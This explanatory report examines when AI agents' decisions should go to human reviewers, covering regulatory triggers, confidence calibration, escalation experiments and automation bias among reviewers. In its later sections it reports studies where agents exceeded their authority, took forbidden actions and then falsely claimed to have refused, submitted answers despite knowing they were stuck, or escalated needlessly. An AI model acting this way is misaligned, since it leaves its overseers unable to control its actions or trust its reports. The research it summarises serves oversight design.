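The draft gives no figure for the "certain value" above which a payment needs approval, and the financial industry does not want one added. In its reply, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked for proportionate principles that are not tied to any one technology, and argued that the practices and case studies should not become prescriptive. The American bank JPMorganChase also supported outcome-focused practices, proportionate to the effect of the AI system.

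Their argument against a single figure is sound. A payment of €10,000 is trivial for a global bank but may be a month's profit for a small broker. Even within one company, an item's price is a poor guide to the loss from a wrong order, as the $300 seal showed.

The objection doesn't justify having no figure. A firm that promises that a person will approve "large" payments can decide after an accident that the payment wasn't large. A regulator could avoid both problems by letting each firm choose its own limit but requiring it to write the limit down and show the error rates and losses it is based on. The final report's call for clear triggers goes some way towards this, although it is voluntary. According to the law firm Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the practices are still likely to influence supervisors, even though they create no new international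 standard.

The cost test can supply a threshold where the guidance gives none, including for approval by two people. In the parts order, where a review costs $15 and a false rejection $100, one buyer's check is worth its cost when a wrong order would lose the company more than about $1,413. Suppose a second, equally accurate buyer checks everything the first approves. If their mistakes are independent, the two catch 84% of wrong orders between them (60%, plus 60% of the remaining 40%). The second check costs about $16.45 per order on average, including false rejections, and stops a wrong order in another 0.48% of orders, so it is worth its cost only when a wrong order would lose the company more than about $3,400.

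If both buyers look at the same order form and it doesn't show the unit, neither will notice that the agent confused boxes with single bearings, so the second approval adds nothing, whatever the value of the order. A company would do better to have the second person count the stock.

### Irreversible and unusual actions

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Infocomm Media Development Authority, 2026) goes further than the Financial Stability Board in describing when an agent should stop. The authority published the voluntary framework for all industries in January and updated it in May. The January version recommends checkpoints before high-stakes actions, such as changing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare, and before irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment.

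Reversibility is easier to judge than the loss from an error, since a programmer can mark "delete" and "pay" as irreversible without knowing the details of a case. But whether an action can be reversed also depends on the circumstances. A programmer who classified actions only by type would mark postponing the inspection as reversible, even though, as the earlier calculation showed, nobody may notice the wear in time to act.

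The framework also recommends a checkpoint when an agent behaves unusually, such as by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The manufacturer could similarly hold any order for more than twice the usual number of bearings. This would catch a wildly wrong quantity but not a slightly wrong one. A check for unusual behavior would not catch bias in the applicant ranking, because an agent that has learned from biased hiring produces rankings that look like the company's past decisions. It might instead flag a ranking with many women near the top.

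Under the framework, users can add their own limits, such as by asking to approve purchases above an amount they choose. This makes sense for a person whose agent spends their own money, but less so for the manufacturer's recruiter, who doesn't bear the harm of a wrong ranking and has an incentive to choose the setting with the fewest interruptions.

The framework favours showing reviewers short, clear requests over long logs or raw data. That helps with the parts order, where the buyer needs the item, quantity, unit, price and supplier. But a short request about the margin figure would leave out the ledger entries that show the doubled freight bill. A request could start with a summary and link to the entries, but a busy manager may never open them. The framework also recommends training reviewers to recognise common failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy, and regularly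 auditing whether their oversight still works.

### Safety decisions

Guidance for industrial equipment is stricter. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that control physical processes, such as the flow in a water plant or the movement of a press.

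The agencies consider AI too unreliable to make critical industrial decisions independently, and they say language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. They want a person to remain responsible for those decisions and the plant to be able to keep operating safely when the AI fails. They also warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant without it.

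This trigger depends on what the action affects, so the manufacturer doesn't need to know the chance of an injury, which it could not learn from its own records.

The company still has to decide which recommendations are safety decisions. Stopping a press because its guard is open is clearly one. Postponing an inspection is harder to recognize as one if it happens in the maintenance planning software, which belongs to another department and nobody thinks of as safety equipment. The agent could also affect safety indirectly, by ordering a cheaper brake part or scheduling two inexperienced operators for the same night shift.

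Making the engineer responsible won't by itself help them find the wear. A company could follow the guidance by having the engineer approve postponements from sensor readings alone, so it still needs the earlier rule that somebody must physically examine the press before a postponement is approved.

### Decisions about people

European law clearly requires a human role for only one of the manufacturer's four recommendations, the applicant ranking. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

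A company may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the first and third cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. That intervention comes after the decision, so Article 22 doesn't always require a checkpoint. A company can comply by having a person take a real part in the decision beforehand or, in some cases, by offering a review afterwards.

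A company can't avoid the rule by adding a person who only clicks "approve". Under the *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (Article 29 Working Party, 2018), written by a body of European data protection authorities, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the system's results without influencing them, the decision is still solely automated.

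In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the rule to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it when deciding whether to lend. The ruling matters for anyone who calls an agent's output a mere recommendation. If the manufacturer's recruiter reads only the top ten names on a ranked list of 200, the other 190 applicants have in effect been rejected automatically, even though a person chooses whom to invite.

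The UK has since rewritten its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in it. Meaningful involvement is now part of the statute itself, but the Act still doesn't specify how many minutes a recruiter should spend or how often they should disagree with the recommendation.

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. People must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

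Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The manufacturer would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them, and tell applicants that it uses such a system. To the extent that it controls the input data, it would also have to make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative, which addresses the cause of a biased ranking more directly than any approval does.

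Neither article generally requires a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border control. Separate confirmation solves part of the problem of the two buyers, since the second person can't simply follow the first, but both may still be looking at the same blurred photograph.

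These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, so the manufacturer can't wait until 2027 to think about its recruiter.

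All these rules focus on the individual decision or on the design of the system. A recruiter with full authority, good training and every applicant's file could satisfy them and still not notice that women rank ten places lower on average than men with the same experience.

### The triggers compared

The table shows how the triggers apply to the manufacturer's four recommendations. "Singapore" means the framework for agents, and "industrial guidance" means the principles on operational technology.

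| Trigger | Where it appears | What the company still has to decide | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Financial Stability Board; Singapore, as a user's own setting | the amount | large parts orders |
| Reversibility | Singapore | how quickly and cheaply someone must be able to undo the action | orders that the supplier won't cancel |
| Effect on people | GDPR Article 22; the AI Act's high-risk uses | what counts as a significant effect, where the law doesn't list it | the applicant ranking |
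| Safety | industrial guidance | which recommendations are safety decisions | the postponed inspection |
| Scope | Financial Stability Board | where the agent's job ends | none, if all four are part of its job |
| Uncertainty | Financial Stability Board, through low confidence; Singapore, through unusual behaviour | the confidence level or the size of the deviation | only errors that the agent doubts or that look odd |

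The triggers for value and safety complement each other, since the first catches the large order but misses the postponement, and the second does the reverse. A company that relied on scope or uncertainty alone might catch none of the four cases, because somebody had asked the agent to order bearings, plan maintenance, rank applicants and calculate a margin, and it may have been confident each time.

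The triggers in the two rows also fail for different reasons. A scope trigger protects mainly against an agent that does something nobody asked for, such as opening personnel files while ordering parts. It is worth having because a well-behaved agent rarely sets it off, so it adds little review work. A confidence trigger depends on how closely the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which the documents leave the company to check.

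Using all six triggers would select many more cases. Suppose the manufacturer's agents make 1,000 proposals an hour and each trigger selects 5% of them. If the triggers never overlap, they select 300 proposals an hour, which would need ten reviewers at two minutes per proposal. Two reviewers are enough if every trigger selects the same 50. The Financial Stability Board lists "resource effectiveness" as a factor to consider, but doesn't say which trigger to relax when there aren't enough reviewers.

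### Analysis that only managers read

None of the six triggers applies to the false fall in gross margin. The figure doesn't move money or machinery, it isn't about an individual, and the agent can correct it at any time.

The guidance says little about when a person should review an AI agent's analysis. The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends that people periodically spot-check the output of generative AI. The nearest thing to a checkpoint for analysis is the draft's case in which a person reviews each prospectus summary before it circulates. The draft doesn't make this a general rule, and GFMA would object if it did. Accounting and auditing standards deal with errors in published accounts, but most reports to managers never reach an auditor.

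Older guidance for American banks addressed the problem more directly. In their 2011 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could identify a model's limits and bring about changes. Effective challenge depended on the reviewers' competence, incentives and influence, much as the Financial Stability Board's idea of meaningful oversight does 15 years later.

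The two regulators also recognised that managers make decisions from reports whose calculations they may not understand. They wanted those reports to be clear and saw value in showing a range of estimates under different assumptions. But they were writing about quantitative models, which apply statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, whereas a margin is a simple subtraction. The range would also have helped little, because every estimate in it would have counted the freight bill twice.

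Suppliers' schemes can widen the gap. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Amazon Web Services, or AWS, 2025) sorts agents into four levels by how much they can do. At the first level, an agent can only read information. At the second, it can make changes, but a person approves each one. At the third, it carries out a task by itself after a person starts it, and at the fourth, it also starts tasks on its own. The security controls become stricter with each level.

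The scheme is meant for planning security, and it is sensible for that purpose. A hijacked agent that can only read the ledger can't pay a criminal, although it may still leak data. But the agent that calculates the gross margin only needs to read the ledger, so it is in the lowest level. If a company also used the levels to decide where to place its reviewers, it would assign several to stationery orders and none to the gross margin figure it uses to decide whether to close a product line.

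The company could instead require a check when a manager makes a decision. Before anyone raises prices or drops a product because of an agent's figure, someone who didn't prepare the report would trace that figure back to the ledger. Tracing might take an hour, which is little time to spend on the one number behind a closure but far too much for each of the hundreds of numbers in a monthly report. But managers often act on a general impression from many reports and may not be able to say which figure persuaded them.

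### What organisations report doing

Many figures are available on the adoption of AI, but they offer little information about oversight. For example, PYMNTS found in its own research that 95% of large financial firms make wide use of newer AI tools in handling data and technology. That figure doesn't show how many of the results people check.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority, 2024) reports a survey in which 118 firms said how far each of their uses of AI made decisions automatically. Firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of uses, but full autonomy in only 2%. The categories in between included systems that decide many cases alone but involve a person when a decision is critical or ambiguous.

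In the same survey, 46% of firms said they only partially understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. If a firm doesn't fully understand its system, its staff may find it hard to tell which decisions are critical or ambiguous. The survey also counted uses of AI rather than decisions, so a fully autonomous system that handles a million payments counts the same as a tool that someone opens twice a month.

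*The state of AI* (McKinsey, 2025) reported a July 2024 survey of 1,491 participants in 101 countries. Among those whose organisations used generative AI, about 27% estimated that employees reviewed all of its output before use, and a similar share put the figure at a fifth or less. The question covered content such as text for customers and was asked before most companies had agents, so the shares may be quite different for purchases or maintenance plans today.

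The participants were also describing their whole organisation, and a senior manager may know the review policy better than what staff do when they are busy. The survey had no question about how many errors the reviews found. An employee who glances at each text for two seconds and one who checks every fact against its source would both count as reviewing everything.

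## Tests of whether AI models know when to ask

A review trigger based on the agent's own confidence is easy to build. The agent gives each recommendation a confidence score, and a person reviews anything below a threshold such as 90%. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes such a trigger in a proposed standard for messages from agents to people. In the paper's demonstration, an agent repairing a software service can't tell which of two settings files is in use. Its confidence falls below 80%, so it asks an engineer.

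### Stated and actual accuracy

To test whether a model is calibrated, researchers group its answers by stated confidence and count the correct ones in each group. The table shows these counts for 123 answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The answers come from the question-answering test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), in the version where the evidence was buried.

| Average stated confidence | Answers | Share that were right |
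|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2 | 0% |
| 86% | 3 | 33% |
| 98.4% | 118 | 81.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 96 of the 118 answers, while a calibrated model would have been right on about 116. If a company had sent every answer with less than 90% confidence to a person, that person would have reviewed five answers, four of them wrong. The other 22 errors would have gone through without review. In the same test, Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried, so a company has to test the model it uses.

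The calibration error is the average gap between stated and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. It is about 19 percentage points in the table. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports errors of about 7 points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 34 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester did better than any of the models. The most accurate model isn't necessarily the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 83% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 Nano about 70%, but their calibration errors were almost the same.

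A calibrated confidence score can still be useless for deciding when a person should review an agent's work. An agent that gets 80% of its orders right and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but the buyer can't tell which orders to check. Researchers therefore also measure how often a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, which would be 50% if the scores were random.

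In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick unsolved geometry problems that it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving, and estimate its chances on each. Its estimate across the 87 problems it then attempted was 71%. A company could use estimates like these to decide which cases to review first, even if it doesn't trust them as probabilities.

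### An experiment on eight models

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested directly whether models escalate when they should. They used four sets of recorded human decisions: whether guests kept or cancelled hotel bookings, whether a lender approved loan applications, whether crowd-workers labelled Wikipedia comments as toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. The eight models were a smaller and a larger one from each of four families (Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral).

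Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a case, such as a loan applicant's credit score and debts, and predicted the decision. It usually also received a hint about how reliable a prediction would be, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second turn, the model saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

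Using the hints, the researchers plotted how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to each model's results and defined its implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, meaning that by the fitted line they would escalate most cases even if their predictions were certain to be right. Model size had no consistent effect, since the larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model did so less readily.

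None of these defaults would suit all the manufacturer's parts orders. The cost rule gave a threshold of 98% for an order with a possible loss of $750 and 75% for one with a possible loss of $60. GPT-5-mini would act too readily on both. GPT-5-nano would ask too often about the order with the smaller possible loss and not often enough about the other.

To measure overconfidence, the researchers removed the hint and checked how often the model still escalated. For example, if it escalated 20% of loan cases both without a hint and with a hint that gave an accuracy of 90%, they would take 90% as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. These estimates were too high in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and condition (66%).

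A model's estimates of its own accuracy can be close on average but far off on particular tasks. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80% and its actual accuracy was 78%, but the estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A company that uses one agent for orders, inspections and applicants therefore has to check the agent's calibration separately for each task.

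The method is indirect, because a model may escalate for reasons other than doubt about its accuracy. A fifth set of cases asked whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. Every model tested escalated at least 68% of the time, and the hint made little difference. The subject may have prompted them to ask. If so, an agent may be less likely to ask about an order for bearings, even if a mistake would be expensive.

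### Instructions and training

The researchers then tried to improve the models' choices when an error is four times as bad as escalating. At that ratio, a model should escalate when its accuracy is below 75% and act when it is above. The table shows how often two of the models chose correctly.

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| State the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
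| Allow more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B needed both more reasoning and a stated cost. With more reasoning alone, it predicted better but escalated less, so it acted in too many cases. Stating the cost takes one sentence, so a company might as well do it. However, even the better model chose wrongly about one time in eight.

Fine-tuning (training a model further on examples) did better. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. Its choices were then 100% correct in nearly every test, including those on films, a topic the researchers had left out of the training.

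Without the hint, the model's score fell to about 84%. Training had taught it to apply the cost rule but not to judge its own accuracy, so it did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. A made-up figure does little harm when an error costs 50 times as much as escalating, because the model should then escalate almost everything. When an error costs four times as much, the threshold for acting is 75%, so a model that always assumes it is at least 75% accurate will always act. At that ratio, only 48% to 68% of the tested model's choices were correct.

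A company could supply the hint from its sample reviews, for example by telling the agent that 97% of the orders it has placed with a supplier were right. That would help with the supplier's orders as a group, but not with a particular order where the storekeeper has mislabelled a shelf.

The experiment's tasks were also much simpler than real recommendations. Each had a yes-or-no answer, whereas an order can be wrong in its item, quantity, supplier or date. The models were small or have since been replaced, so their thresholds are weak evidence about the models companies use today. Still, thresholds differed widely within each model family, which is a good reason to measure a new model's threshold before relying on it.

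### Confidence during long tasks

When a task has many steps, the agent has to estimate whether the whole attempt will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to make 100 software repairs. A second agent built on the same model reviewed each repair and estimated the chance that it worked. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the estimates averaged 73%, but 35% of the repairs worked. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

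The researchers also asked for estimates during the work. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of its attempts, but it fell by about as much in the successful attempts as in the failures. A company that had a person review an attempt whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted successful attempts as well as failures.

Training can improve these estimates too. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for predicting whether its attempt at a simulated household task would succeed. Its calibration error fell from 42 points to below 12. From the first step, the trained model could recognise which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had much more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This would help a company decide which jobs to give to a person from the start, but not spot the occasional failed attempt at a job the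 model usually does well.

### Noticing what is missing

An agent may need to ask even when it has no doubt about its answer. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes three such situations: the agent lacks information it needs, it can't confirm something before the next step, or nobody has clearly authorised the step. An agent that lacks information should ask for the specific item, and one that lacks authorisation should pause, explain the consequences and request approval.

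In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice missing information. They removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agents could ask a simulated person for these facts, but the simulated person answered only questions about a specific gap.

Given all the facts, the four models completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for missing facts, they completed 5% to 39%. On the programming tasks, they completed 67% to 85% with all the facts and 1% to 9% when they had to ask.

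These falls make the agents' questioning look worse than it was, because an agent fails the task if it misses even one gap. If it has a 60% chance of finding each of four gaps, it finds all four only 13% of the time. The researchers also kept only tasks that models almost always failed without asking, whereas many real orders have nothing missing. Still, the agents missed many gaps. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.4's covered 23%. Claude sometimes acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

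Newer models have the same difficulty. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study still in progress, tested four models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. A simulated operator knew facts that weren't in the records, for example that one vehicle had to be back by 10:00. Although the researchers told the models that their first plan would be carried out, GPT-6.1 Sol's first plan was unworkable in 58% of tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash's in 98%. When the models received every fact at the start, their first plans were unworkable in 5% to 28% of tasks, depending on the model.

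The researchers also tested whether the models asked about the right things. They paired facts that changed the best plan with similar facts that didn't, such as the return time of a second vehicle that would be back early anyway. The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions each time but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. A company therefore can't assume that an agent is careful because it asks many questions.

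Rejecting bad plans reduced the share of unworkable plans to between 42% and 58% after up to two revisions. But when 19 volunteers played the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it, even though they had software that checked each plan for them. The manufacturer's buyer has no such software, and may not think to mention a delivery that arrived yesterday and isn't in the stock records yet.

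### Knowing when not to act

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise when they shouldn't go ahead with a task. It uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should carry out one and decline or ask about the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models tested, handling both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models carried out 81% of the tasks they should have, but held back on only 59% of those they shouldn't have carried out.

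In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the warning sign to the agent. In 115 runs, the agent took the action and then claimed to have refused, so a company that relied on the agent's own account would have recorded a successful refusal.

Agents also exceed their authority. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks with different settings and found that they did so 19.2% of the time. More reasoning didn't consistently help. Ordinary pressures caused more overstepping than malicious instructions did, so blocking attackers wouldn't solve the problem. For example, an agent that has to obtain bearings by Friday might sign a year's contract without authorisation because the supplier delivers faster to contract customers. The agent may be right about the delivery date and report high confidence.

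### Three kinds of trigger

Besides relying on the agent's confidence, a company can set fixed rules for certain actions, such as holding any payment to a new payee, or check the output independently and send disagreements to a person.

A fixed rule works whether or not the agent sees a problem. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system that raises an action's risk level if the action affects more than ten records or can't be undone, and lowers the level if the action affects only one record. Actions above a set level wait for approval.

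In Liu and colleagues' tests, agents that should have held back refused about as often on tasks that would change something (63%) as on tasks that only asked for information (62%). Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 that they shouldn't have sent, and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. A rule that held every transfer above $10,000 would have stopped all three, but not the unauthorised $500 transfers that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made after acknowledging that they couldn't complete a required verification.

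An independent check can find errors that no rule about the action would flag. For example, a second program that recalculates the gross margin from the original invoices can detect that the agent counted a freight bill twice. But the check is reliable only if what it compares the output with is correct. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which is about software written by agents, points out that checking a program against its specification can't show that the specification is right. Similarly, if someone has entered a minimum stock of 1,000 bearings instead of 100, a checker that uses the same setting will approve the oversized order.

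Using another AI model as the checker doesn't make the check independent. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict, before work started, whether repairs would succeed, the models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those agreements were right. Telling the models to look for bugs in finished repairs reduced agreement to 44% and raised the share that was right to 38%. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction lowered the scores of good and bad repairs by about the same amount, so it didn't help distinguish them.

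There is some evidence that newer models make better checkers. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when newer models judged whether a text was faithful to its source, their verdicts matched their stated confidence more closely than older models' did, at least with the researchers' own prompts. This supports using a newer model to check a summary against its source document, though the check won't catch errors in the document itself.

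Suppose a fraudster e-mails the manufacturer a €4,000 invoice that appears to come from its usual bearing supplier but gives a new bank account. The agent matches the invoice to a real order and recommends payment with 99% confidence. A second program finds that the name, amount and account on the payment match the invoice. The sum is also below the company's €10,000 limit. Of these safeguards, only a rule that a person must approve the first payment to any new account sends the payment to a person. That person has to phone the supplier on a number the company already had, because the number on the invoice may be the fraudster's.

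| Trigger | An error it could send to a person | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's confidence | an order where the agent can't tell which of two bearings the factory uses | boxes that the agent confidently counts as single bearings |
| A fixed rule about the action | a payment to a fraudster's new account | a wrong quantity below the value limit |
| An independent check of the output | a freight bill counted twice | an order based on a wrong minimum stock level |

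A company can also base the confidence score on past results instead of the agent's own estimate. In Pan and Hou's system, 70% of a tool's score comes from how often its last 100 uses succeeded, and the rest comes from its developer's estimate. Tools that scored above 0.8 succeeded 91% of the time and those below 0.6 only 48%, although the calibration check covered just 20 tasks. This score shows which tools are unreliable, but an ordinary order and a very strange one get the same score if both use the same tool.

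A model's low confidence is a better reason to hold a recommendation for review than its high confidence is to release one. In the software repairs, 62% of the confidence estimates for failed attempts were at least 70%, but only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%. A company can therefore review low-confidence recommendations in addition to those its fixed rules select, without exempting any of the latter because the model is confident. It should test the model first, because one that escalates as readily as Llama 3.3 70B would send the buyer many correct orders to review.

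## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

A trigger that sends the right recommendations to a reviewer prevents no losses if the reviewer approves them all. The value of a checkpoint therefore depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches. Much of the evidence on this comes from experiments on doctors, and some comes from experiments on people who do small paid tasks online.

### Following wrong advice and missing what nobody flagged

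*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) explains that Mosier and colleagues, who named automation bias, divided it into two kinds of error. One is the commission error, in which a person follows wrong advice. In a study of automated electrocardiogram readings described in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

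In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. If the manufacturer's agent marks three of 100 invoices as suspicious, an accountant may pay the other 97 without reading them. *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes, points out that omissions are hard to find because the reader has to notice what is missing. A doctor can spot an impossible dose by reading the note, but has to remember the conversation to notice that the note leaves out an allergy.

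According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and explained over-reliance on machines by how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks attends to those that seem to need attention, and a machine that is usually right rarely seems to need it. Even a conscientious buyer can therefore rely too much on a machine, especially when busy.

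### Rare errors

As an agent improves, its remaining errors may become harder to find. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study in which medical summaries written by language models contained invented statements in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A reader can miss individual errors at rates this low, but a hospital that produces thousands of summaries will accumulate many of them.

A reviewer's own experience can also discourage them from objecting. If half of all orders were wrong, the buyer who catches 60% of wrong orders and rejects 2% of correct ones would be right in 97% of their rejections. If only 2% of orders were wrong, the same buyer, no less perceptive, would be right in 38%. After a few months of finding that most of the orders they rejected were fine, the buyer will probably reject fewer orders and miss more of the wrong ones.

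The errors that remain may also look more convincing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training a model on human feedback teaches it to produce work that looks correct to people, so its errors will tend to be ones people miss. This is an argument about AI-written research rather than a measurement, but it would apply equally to a fluent explanation of why the gross margin fell.

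### What people add to AI on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. These yielded 370 effect sizes, each comparing people working with AI, people alone and AI alone. The paper expresses the differences in standard deviations, which allows comparison between tasks as different as diagnosing patients and spotting fake reviews.

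People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, this loss was 0.27. Creative tasks, such as writing a text, showed a gain of 0.19, but with only 34 effect sizes it could have been due to chance. Approving or rejecting an order is a decision task, so the loss of 0.27 is the relevant result for most checkpoints.

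Who was better at the task mattered even more. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, an AI judged 73% of hotel reviews correctly, people judged 55% correctly, and together they got 69% right. The AI also judged 73% of bird photographs correctly, but people got 81% right, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

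Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis* to cover generative AI, which writes text or produces images. Drawing on 420 papers, they found that people working with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. But the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35, a comparison they could make for only 171 effect sizes. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are less certain than those from 2024. The pattern is the same, though almost all the studies are different.

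*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial with 50 doctors. Those who could use a language model scored a median of 76% on written cases and took 519 seconds per case, compared with 74% and 565 seconds for those who couldn't. Neither difference was statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

Despite these results, a company may have reason to keep the reviewer even when its agent is more accurate. The river study showed that a reviewer can lower accuracy and still save money by catching the most expensive errors, and the meta-analyses can't show whether that happened. They also measure how well people do a whole task with help, whereas a reviewer at a checkpoint has to find errors in finished work.

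### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers have also measured detection directly by planting errors in AI output. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. The doctors missed two-thirds of these on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. In a survey, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

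*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Some doctors must therefore have edited a draft without correcting its error. A company that counts edits as proof of careful review would have wrongly concluded that these doctors had reviewed the drafts carefully.

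Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

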